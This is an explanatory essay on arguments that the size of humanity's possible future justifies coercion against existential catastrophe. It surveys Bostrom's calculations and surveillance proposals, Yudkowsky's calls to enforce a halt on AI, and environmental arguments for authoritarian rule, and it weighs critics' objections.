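# Astronomical stakes as a justification for coercion against catastrophe

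## How does the argument run from future lives to present coercion?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. A war that killed everybody would qualify, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. A nuclear war would not qualify if its survivors rebuilt civilisation. Philosophers began to treat existential catastrophes as a separate class of events in the early 2000s, and some of them concluded that preventing them matters more than almost any other goal, because so many people could live later if humanity survives.

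If a slightly safer future outweighs nearly any present loss, it seems to outweigh the losses that governments impose when they watch, restrict or detain people. Coercion means making people act or refrain by force, threat or legal penalty, and it includes compulsory surveillance and detention. Many moral views restrict it with side constraints, which are limits on what anyone may do to a person even when breaking them would bring more good. Such a constraint forbids a surgeon to kill one person for his organs, even to save five patients.

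### Bostrom's sums

The argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a thousand lives has an expected value of a hundred lives.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this to the whole future in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), beginning with the lives lost by settling space late. He put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at 10^13 (a 1 followed by thirteen zeros), and supposed that an average star could sustain 10^10 people. On those figures, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost with every second of delay. If future people are minds running on computers, the loss rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

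Bostrom concluded that this argument favours safety over speed, even though it looks like a case for haste. Galaxies last billions of years, while any delay that people can realistically affect lasts years or decades, so the chance of never reaching them matters far more than the date of arrival. Because one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, he held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For standard utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, he summarized the moral imperative as "Minimize existential risk!" The case for coercion depends on what extinction would forfeit, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste* suggests calling "astronomical stakes", reserving "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay.

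Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, first gave more modest figures. A population of one billion living on Earth for one billion years would live 10^18 years in total, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, is therefore worth 10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives, or a hundred million.

Bostrom's larger estimates assume that humanity settles space. The first is 10^34 years of biological human life across the part of the universe that humanity could still reach, which extends to 4.74 gigaparsecs, or about 15 billion light years. Bostrom calculates the number of stars in this region from the average density of ordinary matter (his inputs imply roughly 3 × 10^19 stars of the sun's mass). He then assumes one habitable planet for every thousand stars, with a billion people living on each planet for a billion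 years. For the second estimate, 10^54 years of subjective experience, he assumes the same number of stars but has minds run on computers instead of in biological bodies. If one star can power 10^42 operations a second and a human brain needs 10^17, each star supports 10^25 minds. Over five billion years, the minds supported by all the stars would have about 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

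Bostrom then gives the largest estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and calculates that reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point would still be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His inputs actually give 10^30. The error understates his case, so it doesn't harm the argument, but it suggests how hard it is to notice mistakes in numbers of this size.

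Other philosophers have since based a more general position on such calculations. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) defines longtermism as roughly the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, first circulated in 2019) divides a stronger version, strong longtermism, into two claims. The axiological claim, which concerns value, is that in a wide class of decisions the best options are among the few whose expected effects on the very long-run future are best. The deontic claim is that the options people ought to choose in those decisions are also among those few. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper's 2021 version gives a cautious estimate in which a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, at ten billion lives a century, yields 10^14 expected lives.

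### The argument in steps

With coercion among the measures on offer, the argument runs as follows.

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, N further lives are expected.
2. Those lives are worth living, their value adds up, and each counts equally whenever it occurs.
3. A certain measure cuts the probability of existential catastrophe by d.
4. The measure costs people now alive C, counted in lives or fractions of lives.
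5. The measure is right if d × N exceeds C.
6. N is so large that d × N exceeds almost any C, even when d is tiny.
7. So almost any measure that cuts the probability at all is right, and coercive measures are no exception.

The formula in step 5 comes from comparing two expected values. If p is the present probability of catastrophe, the expected number of future lives without the measure is (1 − p) × N. With the measure, it is (1 − p + d) × N, but present people lose C. Subtracting the first value from the second cancels p and leaves d × N − C. The present level of risk therefore doesn't affect the verdict, as long as the measure lowers that risk by d. The measure breaks even when d = C / N.

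An example with an invented figure for the harm shows how low that point is. Suppose that a programme of compulsory surveillance leaves each of 8 billion people worse off by the equivalent of 1% of a life, or a little under ten months out of eighty years. The total harm is equivalent to losing 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. With Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, the programme breaks even at d = 8 × 10^-9, or one chance in 125 million. If it cuts the risk by 10^-8, the amount in Bostrom's example, the expected benefit exceeds the harm by 20 million lives.

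The next table repeats the calculation for other values of N and for a far worse measure that kills half the people now alive, counting each death as one whole life.

| Future lives (N) | Break-even d if everyone loses 1% of a life | Break-even d if half of humanity dies |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (a 0.1% chance of a billion more years on Earth) | 8 × 10^-7 | 4 × 10^-5 |
| 10^16 (a billion people on Earth for a billion years) | 8 × 10^-9 | 4 × 10^-7 |
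| 10^32 (biological people in space) | 8 × 10^-25 | 4 × 10^-23 |
| 10^52 (minds on computers) | 8 × 10^-45 | 4 × 10^-43 |

Even with the Earth-bound figure of 10^16 future lives, then, the formula would justify four billion deaths to cut the risk of catastrophe by one in two million.

Step 2 carries much of the weight. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument would not get off the ground if well-being counted for less the later it came. At a discount of 1% a year, everything after the next century, however long it lasted, would hold only about 37% of the total value of a steady and endless future. Bostrom considered another way of rejecting the step in 2003. On a person-affecting view, obligations run mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, and lives that never begin are no loss. Extinction would then cost each living person perhaps forty years, which Bostrom placed in the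 same range as world poverty and disease: very important, but not dominating everything else. For 8 billion people with life spans of eighty years, that is 4 billion lives, and the surveillance programme in the illustration would have to cut the risk by two whole percentage points to break even. (Bostrom added that the stakes could become astronomical again if some people now alive had even a small chance of surviving to enjoy the settled galaxy.)

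### Maxipok and its limits

Bostrom's maxipok rule, which he based on the sums, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He first stated it in 2002 and repeated it in 2013.

Maxipok does not include C, so taken literally it is more demanding than the formula in step 5. Suppose the surveillance programme cut the risk by only 10^-9. With 10^16 future lives, the benefit would be 10 million lives and the harm 80 million, so the programme would not be justified under the formula. A literal follower of maxipok would still adopt it, because it makes an OK outcome slightly more likely.

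Bostrom, however, calls the rule at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", not a principle of absolute validity, since there are clearly moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He also confines it to people acting from an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole. He considers it useful for setting priorities, above all among philanthropic causes, because altruism is scarce and he wants it to go where it does most good. He presents the sums as the simplest case, in which the value of lives adds up and timing is irrelevant, and he warns in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise problems that theories of this kind have not solved.

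Bostrom's 2013 paper gives reasons both for and against coercion. He writes that some future dangers might require each state to monitor and regulate every significant group or individual in its territory, and he later described one such system, the "high-tech panopticon". But he also warns that people could exploit speculative talk of risk to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies and restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could easily increase existential risk on net. Without adequate safeguards, global surveillance could lead to permanent totalitarian rule, which is itself an existential catastrophe by his definition. So d must be the danger a measure removes minus the danger it creates, and it may not be positive.

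### From resources to force

Most of this literature is about money and careers. Greaves and MacAskill's main example is Shivani, a philanthropist with $10,000 who wants to spend it where it would most improve the world. She gives up her own money and violates nobody's rights. As Thornley summarises it, their case for the deontic claim depends on a principle of "stakes-sensitivity" and covers only actions that violate no serious moral constraint. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is true. A donor's extra $10,000 fits easily within the minimal form, but it is much less clear that a policy reordering the lives of 8 billion people does.

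However, an argument about how to use resources is closer to an argument about coercion than it looks. Greaves and MacAskill allow that Shivani could control a government fund, and governments raise their funds through taxes, which they enforce with legal penalties. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett 2023) explores "institutional longtermism", the view that very long-term effects should weigh significantly when people evaluate institutions. Courts, police forces and legislatures are institutions, and a large part of what they do is coerce people.

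Bostrom himself took this step early, for one special case, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He imagines that a laboratory has built an advanced nanotechnology with which a single malicious person could destroy the biosphere, and that some states refuse to regulate it. If persuasion failed, he argues, other states would have to use or threaten force, pre-emptively if necessary, and preventing humanity's destruction would override the usual prohibition on violating sovereignty. He limits the force to what the threat requires and suggests compensating the people of the offending country. Bostrom stipulates that inaction would lead to existential catastrophe "with high probability", far above 10^-8, so somebody who cared only about people now alive could reach the same verdict. The argument in seven steps goes much further, because it would license force for a minute reduction in risk.

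Critics fear that readers will take the larger step. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), the philosopher Émile P. Torres argues that people who believe the stakes are so high "may be quite willing to use extraordinary means" against anyone in their way. Torres also reads Bostrom's 10^54 example as a direction to sacrifice billions of living people for a minuscule cut in risk. Bostrom's text compares two benefits, ranking a reduction in existential risk above saving a billion lives. Anyone who accepts side constraints can still distinguish leaving people unsaved for a greater good from killing or imprisoning them for it. Yet Torres has found a real gap in the argument. C is the same size whether volunteers accept the cost or police impose it, so if d × N > C were the whole test of right action, there would be no moral difference between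 failing to save people and actively harming them.

Singer (2021), himself a utilitarian, takes up Torres's point in *The hinge of history*. He writes that focusing on existential risk can make other problems seem almost insignificant and provide a rationale for "doing almost anything" to improve the odds of survival. He compares this to Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, which gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes. Singer does not accuse any present proponent of being willing to accept atrocities, and he adds that Marx did not foresee a terror in his name either. Because the comparison is about what later followers may do with an idea, it would keep some force even if every current longtermist writer rejected step 7, but it does not settle whether step 7 follows from the premises.

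The conclusion follows only if several claims are all true, and a critic can contest any of them. N must be as large as Bostrom says, and lives that may never begin must count as fully as lives in progress. Somebody must be able to estimate d well enough to act on it, after subtracting whatever risk the coercion adds. The argument also assumes that expected value remains a sound guide when the probabilities are minute and the numbers vast, and that a loss of liberty can be measured in lives at all. Side constraints must either not exist or give way when the stakes are high enough, and people who are unsure which moral theory is right must still have reason to act on the calculation. Even for those who judge acts by their outcomes, the argument works only if calculating case by case produces better results than a firm rule against coercion. Finally, a government that acts on the argument must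 have the standing to impose its conclusion on people who reject the reasoning, under laws that protect their rights even in emergencies.

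## Which coercive measures have been defended?

Few of the writers who have defended coercion against catastrophe use all seven steps of that argument. Most published proposals describe a likely danger and a measure that would remove much of it. When d is that large, protecting the 8 billion people now alive may be enough to justify the measure, so even a reader who gives no weight to unborn generations has to answer the case for it.

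### Force against a state that refuses to regulate

Bostrom already argued this way in 2002, when he defended pre-emptive force against states that will not control a lethal nanotechnology. Those states would have to limit its uses and accept thorough monitoring until reliable defences existed, but they would not have to ban it.

Bostrom justifies the force by arguing that a government that goes ahead without adequate regulation commits an act of aggression, even if it has used no violence. He says it endangers the rest of the world more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. This argument is much closer to a claim of self-defence than to a calculation of how many future lives are at stake. It depends on the factual claims that catastrophe will very probably follow if nobody acts and that force will prevent it.

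Bostrom also wants the public to consider the scenario in advance. Democracies find it hard to act decisively without some popular support, and the first visible demonstration of the danger might kill everybody. The proposal is risky because the attacking states would go to war over a forecast they could never safely test.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) extends the worry from one laboratory to technology in general. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot un-invent a technology.

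Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. To keep the easy method secret, governments might close every physics department, but the banned students would speculate about the reason, and scientists abroad would rediscover the method. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

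The hypothesis itself runs as follows. If technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom gives that condition three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people well enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law.
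- The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

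Bostrom arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Censorship only delays rediscovery, controls on materials fail when the materials are everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter people who accept their own destruction. He concludes that a general defence needs policing that can stop any individual and global governance that can bind states. Global governance matters most where states or markets cause the danger, as with a weapon that rewards whoever strikes first, or a far worse form of global warming, which would be a commons problem of the kind the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous. It would also support the policing. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, Bostrom writes, a state that declined to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community".

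### The freedom tag and the 1% suspect

Bostrom sketches such policing in a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that continuously upload encrypted video and sound. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer over an audio link or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them, which includes most buildings and vehicles. The system blurs intimate body parts, and software and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. Bostrom deliberately gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers of the range of ways a government could use it.

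Descriptions of the scheme often cite a cost of $140 per person per year, but this is a hypothetical price. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about that level, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion. That was under 1% of world GDP after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, and slightly over 1% at market exchange rates. Bostrom adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

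Without universal monitoring, frightened governments might turn to preventive detention. Bostrom imagines a policy of imprisoning anyone who, according to "some set of unreliable indicators", has a greater than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city or do something worse. He predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He describes this policy without recommending it, and his notes mention milder versions, such as denying weak suspects access to dangerous equipment or making only people on a watch list wear the monitoring tag.

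The policy could tempt even a government that cared nothing for the far future, because a suspect with a 1% chance of destroying a city of a million people represents 10,000 expected deaths, against one person's liberty. It would still imprison many innocent people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At exactly one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide, and detaining a hundred innocent people for each of them would mean 800,000 innocent detainees.

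For the same reason, the case for the larger surveillance scheme does not depend on astronomical stakes. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a drop of more than 50% in world GDP lasting over a decade. He sets this threshold below extinction because he thinks that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions.

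The illustrative programme takes 1% of a life from each of 8 billion people, which adds up to 80 million whole lives. If 15% of humanity, or 1.2 billion people, each lost forty years out of eighty in a disaster, the loss would equal 600 million whole lives. The programme would therefore break even if it cut the risk of such a disaster by about 13 percentage points. That is a demanding threshold, but someone could reach it by assuming that "easy nukes" or an equivalent have a one in five chance of appearing and that the programme would prevent two thirds of the resulting disasters. The disagreement would then be about those two estimates, and about whether a government may trade liberty for lives at all.

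Bostrom considers building the capacity for a panopticon before anybody has found a black ball, and leaving it largely unused. A panopticon would take many years to construct, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead, for instance when a blogger explains how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. He concedes that building the capacity early would create "turnkey totalitarianism", and suggests designs in which several independent parties must agree before the system operates.

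### Huemer and the diversity of human beings

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado who usually argues for a minimal state or none, reached a similar conclusion in a 2020 blog post, *The Case for Tyranny*. He begins by estimating the number of future people. If humanity lasts another million years, with an average population of 8 billion and lives of eighty years, there will be 100 trillion future lives (8 × 10^9 × 10^6 / 80 = 10^14). A decision that carries a one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore has an expected loss of 100 million lives.

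The rest of Huemer's argument barely uses the figure of 100 trillion lives. He expects technology to keep getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and to remain open to abuse, until a single person can destroy everything. With 8 billion people of every temperament, he writes, somebody will do it almost immediately. A danger that close to certain would justify drastic action for the sake of people alive today, so the 100 trillion lives matter only to readers who think the danger is remote.

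Huemer finds controls on particular technologies inadequate because nobody can foresee every method of destruction. He also doubts defensive technology, since destroying things tends to take fewer resources than protecting them. That leaves close monitoring of everyone at all times, "especially" of government officials, though he includes a blank for readers to fill in with a better alternative. He says that his title exaggerates and that no interesting argument supports concentration camps or bans on criticising the government. One reader objected that states have been the best instrument for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but replied that this does not reduce the danger from individuals.

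### Changing people, or reweighing their liberties

Another way to deal with dangerous individuals is to change what people want. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology evolved for life in small groups and is inadequate now that technology lets a few people do enormous harm. They defend more surveillance in liberal democracies and research into moral enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biomedical means to make people more altruistic and just. In an earlier article, they suggested that moral enhancements should be obligatory if safe ones were developed. Their case depends on the claim that education and ordinary law will not improve conduct quickly enough.

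Bostrom doubts that enhancement could do much against something like "easy nukes". Nobody knows whether such a disaster would require one ill-disposed person or thousands. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, halving the number of such people removes only between 5% and 10% of the risk, because halving is about 0.3 of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale and the range spans three to six factors. Huemer, replying to a reader, similarly argues that culture already makes murder rare by training people not to kill, but not rare enough for a world that any one of 8 billion people could end.

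Richard Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, defended restrictions on liberty on more familiar grounds in *Catastrophe* (2004). He applies cost-benefit analysis to dangers such as bioterrorism and asteroid impacts, and treats civil liberties as interests to weigh against safety. The greater the danger, the less extensive a liberty should be. The calculation can use ordinary estimates of harm to people now alive, so the contested premise is the moral claim that no part of a liberty is exempt from the weighing. Someone who believes in side constraints would reject that claim even if she accepted all his figures.

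### Enforcing a halt to AI

The most explicit recent proposals for force concern artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of their largest AI systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responded in *Time* magazine that six months was far too short. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces, and for the closure of the largest computing clusters. Under his proposal, governments would track every graphics processor sold and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement. He wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a shooting war, and he wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of a nuclear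 exchange.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for a halt in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out legal terms for enforcing one. Parties could not develop superintelligence, and an international agency would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Article XII permits "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware, against any state or group that credible evidence links to a forbidden project. These actions could target countries that never joined the treaty or have withdrawn from it.

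The drafters attach conditions much like the ones Bostrom set in 2002. An action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies, milder steps such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first. The attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seek territory or regime change, and the agency's Executive Council reviews what it did. These limits are tighter than those in Yudkowsky's essay. The exception for emergencies leaves a gap, though, because a government that feared superintelligence enough to bomb a data centre would probably think it faced an emergency.

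MIRI's researchers have developed the same idea at greater length. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher included sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure among the possible responses to violators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) then proposed halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risks it describes. According to MIRI, the agreement's central measures are limits on the scale of training and restrictions on some research. Abecassis presents the agreement as a defensive military coalition, like those that former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat. MIRI's summary of May 2026 keeps the premise that catastrophe is "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

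These proposals are based on the danger to people now alive. Yudkowsky warned that everyone would die, including children who had done nothing wrong, and the preamble to the draft treaty refers to "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". Future generations would also never exist, but the case for coercion doesn't depend on counting them if superintelligence will probably kill 8 billion people.

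Their case therefore depends mostly on their estimate of that probability. Suppose, for example, that enforcing the halt brought a one-in-fifty chance of a nuclear war that killed half of humanity. Counting only the living, enforcement would have to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point to break even. If the war were certain, it would have to cut the risk by fifty points. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom could accept even a certain war, but someone who puts the danger at 1% could accept it only by counting future lives as well. The AI case becomes an argument from astronomical stakes only when it depends on those future lives.

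Arguing from the interests of people alive today also suits an audience of governments. In a 2026 online discussion of a paper that evaluated AI policy from the standpoint of existing people, Bostrom said that this standpoint is a poor description of how humanity makes governance decisions, but a better one than the impersonal perspective of his 2002, 2003 and 2013 papers, which is neutrally concerned with everybody who might ever live. He still thought it worth working out what each perspective implies.

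### Do these arguments license atrocity?

Torres and Singer warn that people could use belief in astronomical stakes to excuse atrocities. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group of scholars has built the study of existential risk on contested commitments, including longtermism and total utilitarianism, and that decisions about dangers to everyone need far wider participation. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach similarly ask in the Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* (2022) who decides which people must make sacrifices and what they must give up.

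Kaspersen and Wallach imagine governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to defence against asteroids, ordering universities to work on tracking and requisitioning factories to build missiles. They call the idea absurd, since an impact may not threaten humanity for millions of years. But it is hard to reject under the seven-step argument. If the programme used up the equivalent of a quarter of everyone's life, or 2 billion lives in total, and 10^16 future lives were at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by two in ten million would offset the loss. The critics' charge is strongest against this kind of reasoning, in which the size of the future makes up for the low probability of the threat. It is weaker against "easy nukes" or Yudkowsky's airstrikes, which could be defended even if nobody valued future generations. Opponents of those measures have to dispute the probabilities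 or defend a limit on what governments may do to people.

Bostrom passes no overall judgment on surveillance or world government, so it is a mistake to present the panopticon as his policy. He writes that both could have very bad consequences. Despots could use social control to survive rebellions, an intolerant majority could deny dissenters the protection of anonymity, and people who felt permanently on the record might stop saying anything provocative. A world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anybody to try an alternative.

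Bostrom's defence has limits. He says he will write "almost nothing" about the downsides because they are already well known, and most of the paper argues for building such powers. He adds that even if a surveillance project made totalitarian rule more likely, the danger might be worth accepting. He also says that, as far as the hypothesis goes, it would in theory be satisfactory for one dominant superpower to impose a scheme on the rest of the world in a dire emergency. He claims to have found a real reason for building these powers, with a strength roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not estimate that probability.

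## What did environmental writers argue about authoritarian rule?

In the late 1960s and 1970s, some environmental writers argued for coercion on the grounds that choices that make sense for each person could ruin everybody. Some concluded that democracy could not survive the shortages they expected. Political theorists call the strongest version of this argument eco-authoritarianism, the view that averting ecological disaster requires authoritarian rule. Its supporters seldom counted future generations among the potential victims, because they expected famine, exhausted resources or, later, a ruined climate within a few decades.

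### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to everybody. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it, while the overgrazing harms every herder a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten herders share the pasture and that each extra animal earns its owner 1 unit but reduces the group's earnings by 1.5 units through lost grazing, or 0.15 each. The owner gains 0.85 overall, so every herder adds an animal. Each herder then gains 1 unit and loses 1.5, a net loss of 0.5.

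A herder who holds back out of conscience does worse still, since he loses 1.35 units to the other nine animals and gains nothing. Hardin, whose real subject was population, added that appeals to conscience fail over time. He reasoned that if considerate people have fewer children than inconsiderate ones, and children take after their parents, each generation will contain fewer considerate people. Later evidence has gone against that forecast. Women had about five children each in the late 1960s and have fewer than two and a half today, and much of the fall happened in countries that never limited family size by law. The pasture is a poor model of births, but it is still a good model of overfishing and air pollution.

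Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He compared it to the law against bank robbery, which does not rely on the robber's sense of responsibility. Similarly, people dislike paying taxes but vote to make them compulsory, because voluntary taxes would favour those who refused to pay. Hardin recommended only coercion that a majority of the people affected had accepted. This condition rules out coercion imposed by a dictator or a committee of experts. It does little to protect an outvoted minority, however, and Hardin wanted the majority to be able to restrict even the freedom to have children.

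Six years later, in *Lifeboat Ethics*, Hardin (1974) defended force against people who had no vote. He argued against foreign aid and open immigration by comparing each rich country to a lifeboat among swimmers. The boat holds fifty people and has room for ten more, while a hundred others are in the water. Taking everyone aboard would drown everyone. Filling the last ten places would use up what Hardin called the "safety factor", the spare capacity that might save the boat in bad weather, so he would admit nobody. In another version of the essay, republished by the Garrett Hardin Society, he wrote that where human survival is at stake, people must accept responsibilities before they can have rights.

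In the lifeboat metaphor of 1974, rich countries are lifeboats and the world's poor are swimmers trying to board. Border guards would use force on the poor, but only the citizens of rich countries would have agreed to the policy. The metaphor also treats the number of seats as fixed, yet world population has grown from about four billion in 1974 to more than eight billion, while deaths from famine have fallen.

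### Scarcity and the end of liberal government

The American economist Robert Heilbroner doubted that democracies would agree to enough coercion. In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), he expected population growth, nuclear weapons and the environmental limits on industry to threaten civilisation together. He thought that voters in rich countries would refuse to consume less, and that hunger would bring harsh governments to power in poor ones. Only a state that could command far more obedience than a democracy might get its people through. Heilbroner found this conclusion painful, but he accepted that such governments might be necessary if survival was at issue.

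In *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), the political scientist William Ophuls gave a historical explanation for the same fear. He argued that liberal democracy had developed while resources were abundant, first land and then fossil fuel. Growth had allowed governments to settle conflicts by giving everybody more. Once growth stopped, they would have to decide who got less, and Ophuls expected this to require much stronger authority, partly held by ecological experts. He would have preferred people to restrain themselves in small, frugal communities.

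Heilbroner and Ophuls may have underestimated how much restraint elected governments can impose. Britain's Labour government rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which had not been done even during the war. The policy was unpopular, but it did not require ending elections. However, it lasted only two years, whereas Heilbroner and Ophuls had in mind restraint with no foreseeable end.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, came closest to the later literature on existential risk. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He wanted them to give more weight to forecasts of doom than to hopeful ones, and never to gamble with humanity's existence. He granted that a well-meaning and well-informed tyranny could impose sacrifices more easily than a democracy, where people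 not yet born have no vote. But he regarded tyranny as a grim possibility, and he spent much of the book attacking the Marxist utopia in whose name the communist autocracies of his day ruled.

Jonas's duty to ensure that humanity continues does not depend on N, the number of future lives. It is equally strong whether the future holds ten billion lives or 10^52. Heilbroner thought that no calculation of self-interest could persuade people to make sacrifices for posterity, but he hoped that a felt bond with later generations would. Hardin and Ophuls feared mostly for people already alive and their children.

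So if disaster proved unlikely, none of these writers could still defend authoritarian rule by pointing to the size of the future. Their case also fails if authoritarian governments protect the environment no better than democracies do.

### Experts, autocrats and the climate

In *The Climate Change Challenge and the Failure of Democracy* (2007), the Australian physician David Shearman and philosopher Joseph Wayne Smith applied the argument to climate change and welcomed the authoritarian rule Heilbroner had dreaded. According to the bookseller IberLibro's description of the book, they hold that the operation of liberal democracy is the fundamental problem behind environmental destruction. They wanted a trained elite to govern instead, much like the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*.

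Loftus (2015), in *Democratic and Practical Engagements with Environmental Values*, explains that the newer writers look to China, whereas Heilbroner and Ophuls, writing in the 1970s, had the Soviet planned economy in the background. Shearman and Smith claim only that the system of government in China and Singapore has more potential to solve the environmental crisis than market liberal democracy. They do not want the world to copy either country.

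In *The Coming of Environmental Authoritarianism* (2010), Mark Beeson, who studies the politics of East Asia, mainly predicted that environmental damage would help authoritarian governments survive or return in China and South-East Asia, because weak democracies would struggle with shortages and unrest. He also allowed that banning unsustainable behaviour might become essential to civilised life, but he did not present this as attractive.

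The political theorist Ross Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, focuses more on when authoritarian power would be legitimate than on whether it would work. He divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has foundational legitimacy if it keeps its citizens safe and appears able to continue. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways the people it governs can accept. Today that usually means holding elections and respecting individual rights. In earlier centuries it often meant having a ruler of the right religion or family, which is why Mittiga calls this level contingent.

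A government can normally satisfy both levels at once. The two may conflict in an emergency, and Mittiga then prioritizes safety because people must be alive to live well. He points out that democracies already behave this way. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court, during the American Civil War. Democratic governments restricted movement and delayed elections during the COVID-19 pandemic.

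Mittiga thinks climate change is, or may soon become, dangerous enough to justify similar steps. If nothing milder would work, a government might restrict meat-heavy diets, censor climate denial, or bar people with significant ties to polluting industries from public office. It might also create institutions that could overturn referendums against carbon taxes.

But he says the measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success and go no further than the emergency requires. He calls his argument a warning about what inaction may lead to, and he denies that good climate policy could by itself make a fully authoritarian regime such as China's legitimate. He also holds that a government that fails to act adequately on the climate is illegitimate, however democratic it is.

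Under these conditions the extra powers lapse once the threat has passed, although Mittiga admits that a long climate crisis may permanently change what people accept. The astronomical argument has no such stopping point, because N remains vast after any particular danger is over. Mittiga also ranks future generations lower. He lists concern for them among the new standards of contingent legitimacy that climate change may bring, so it would normally give way to the safety of a government's own citizens.

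The argument is weakest where it moves from "people must live before they can live well" to putting safety before rights. A society needs some security before anybody in it can enjoy rights, but it doesn't follow that every gain in security outranks every right. A country that loses thousands of people to a heatwave can still hold an election the next month. Mittiga's principle applies most clearly where climate change threatens the survival of organised society, which is still a forecast for most countries.

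### Cannot act, or will not?

Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, deny that climate change justifies emergency powers. They argue that such powers exist for dangers that are urgent, sudden and temporary, when a legislature has no time to pass an ordinary law. Climate change is urgent, but there is time to legislate. Advocates of emergency rule therefore believe that democracies will not act, rather than that they cannot, and Lazar and Wallace call this a refusal of democracy.

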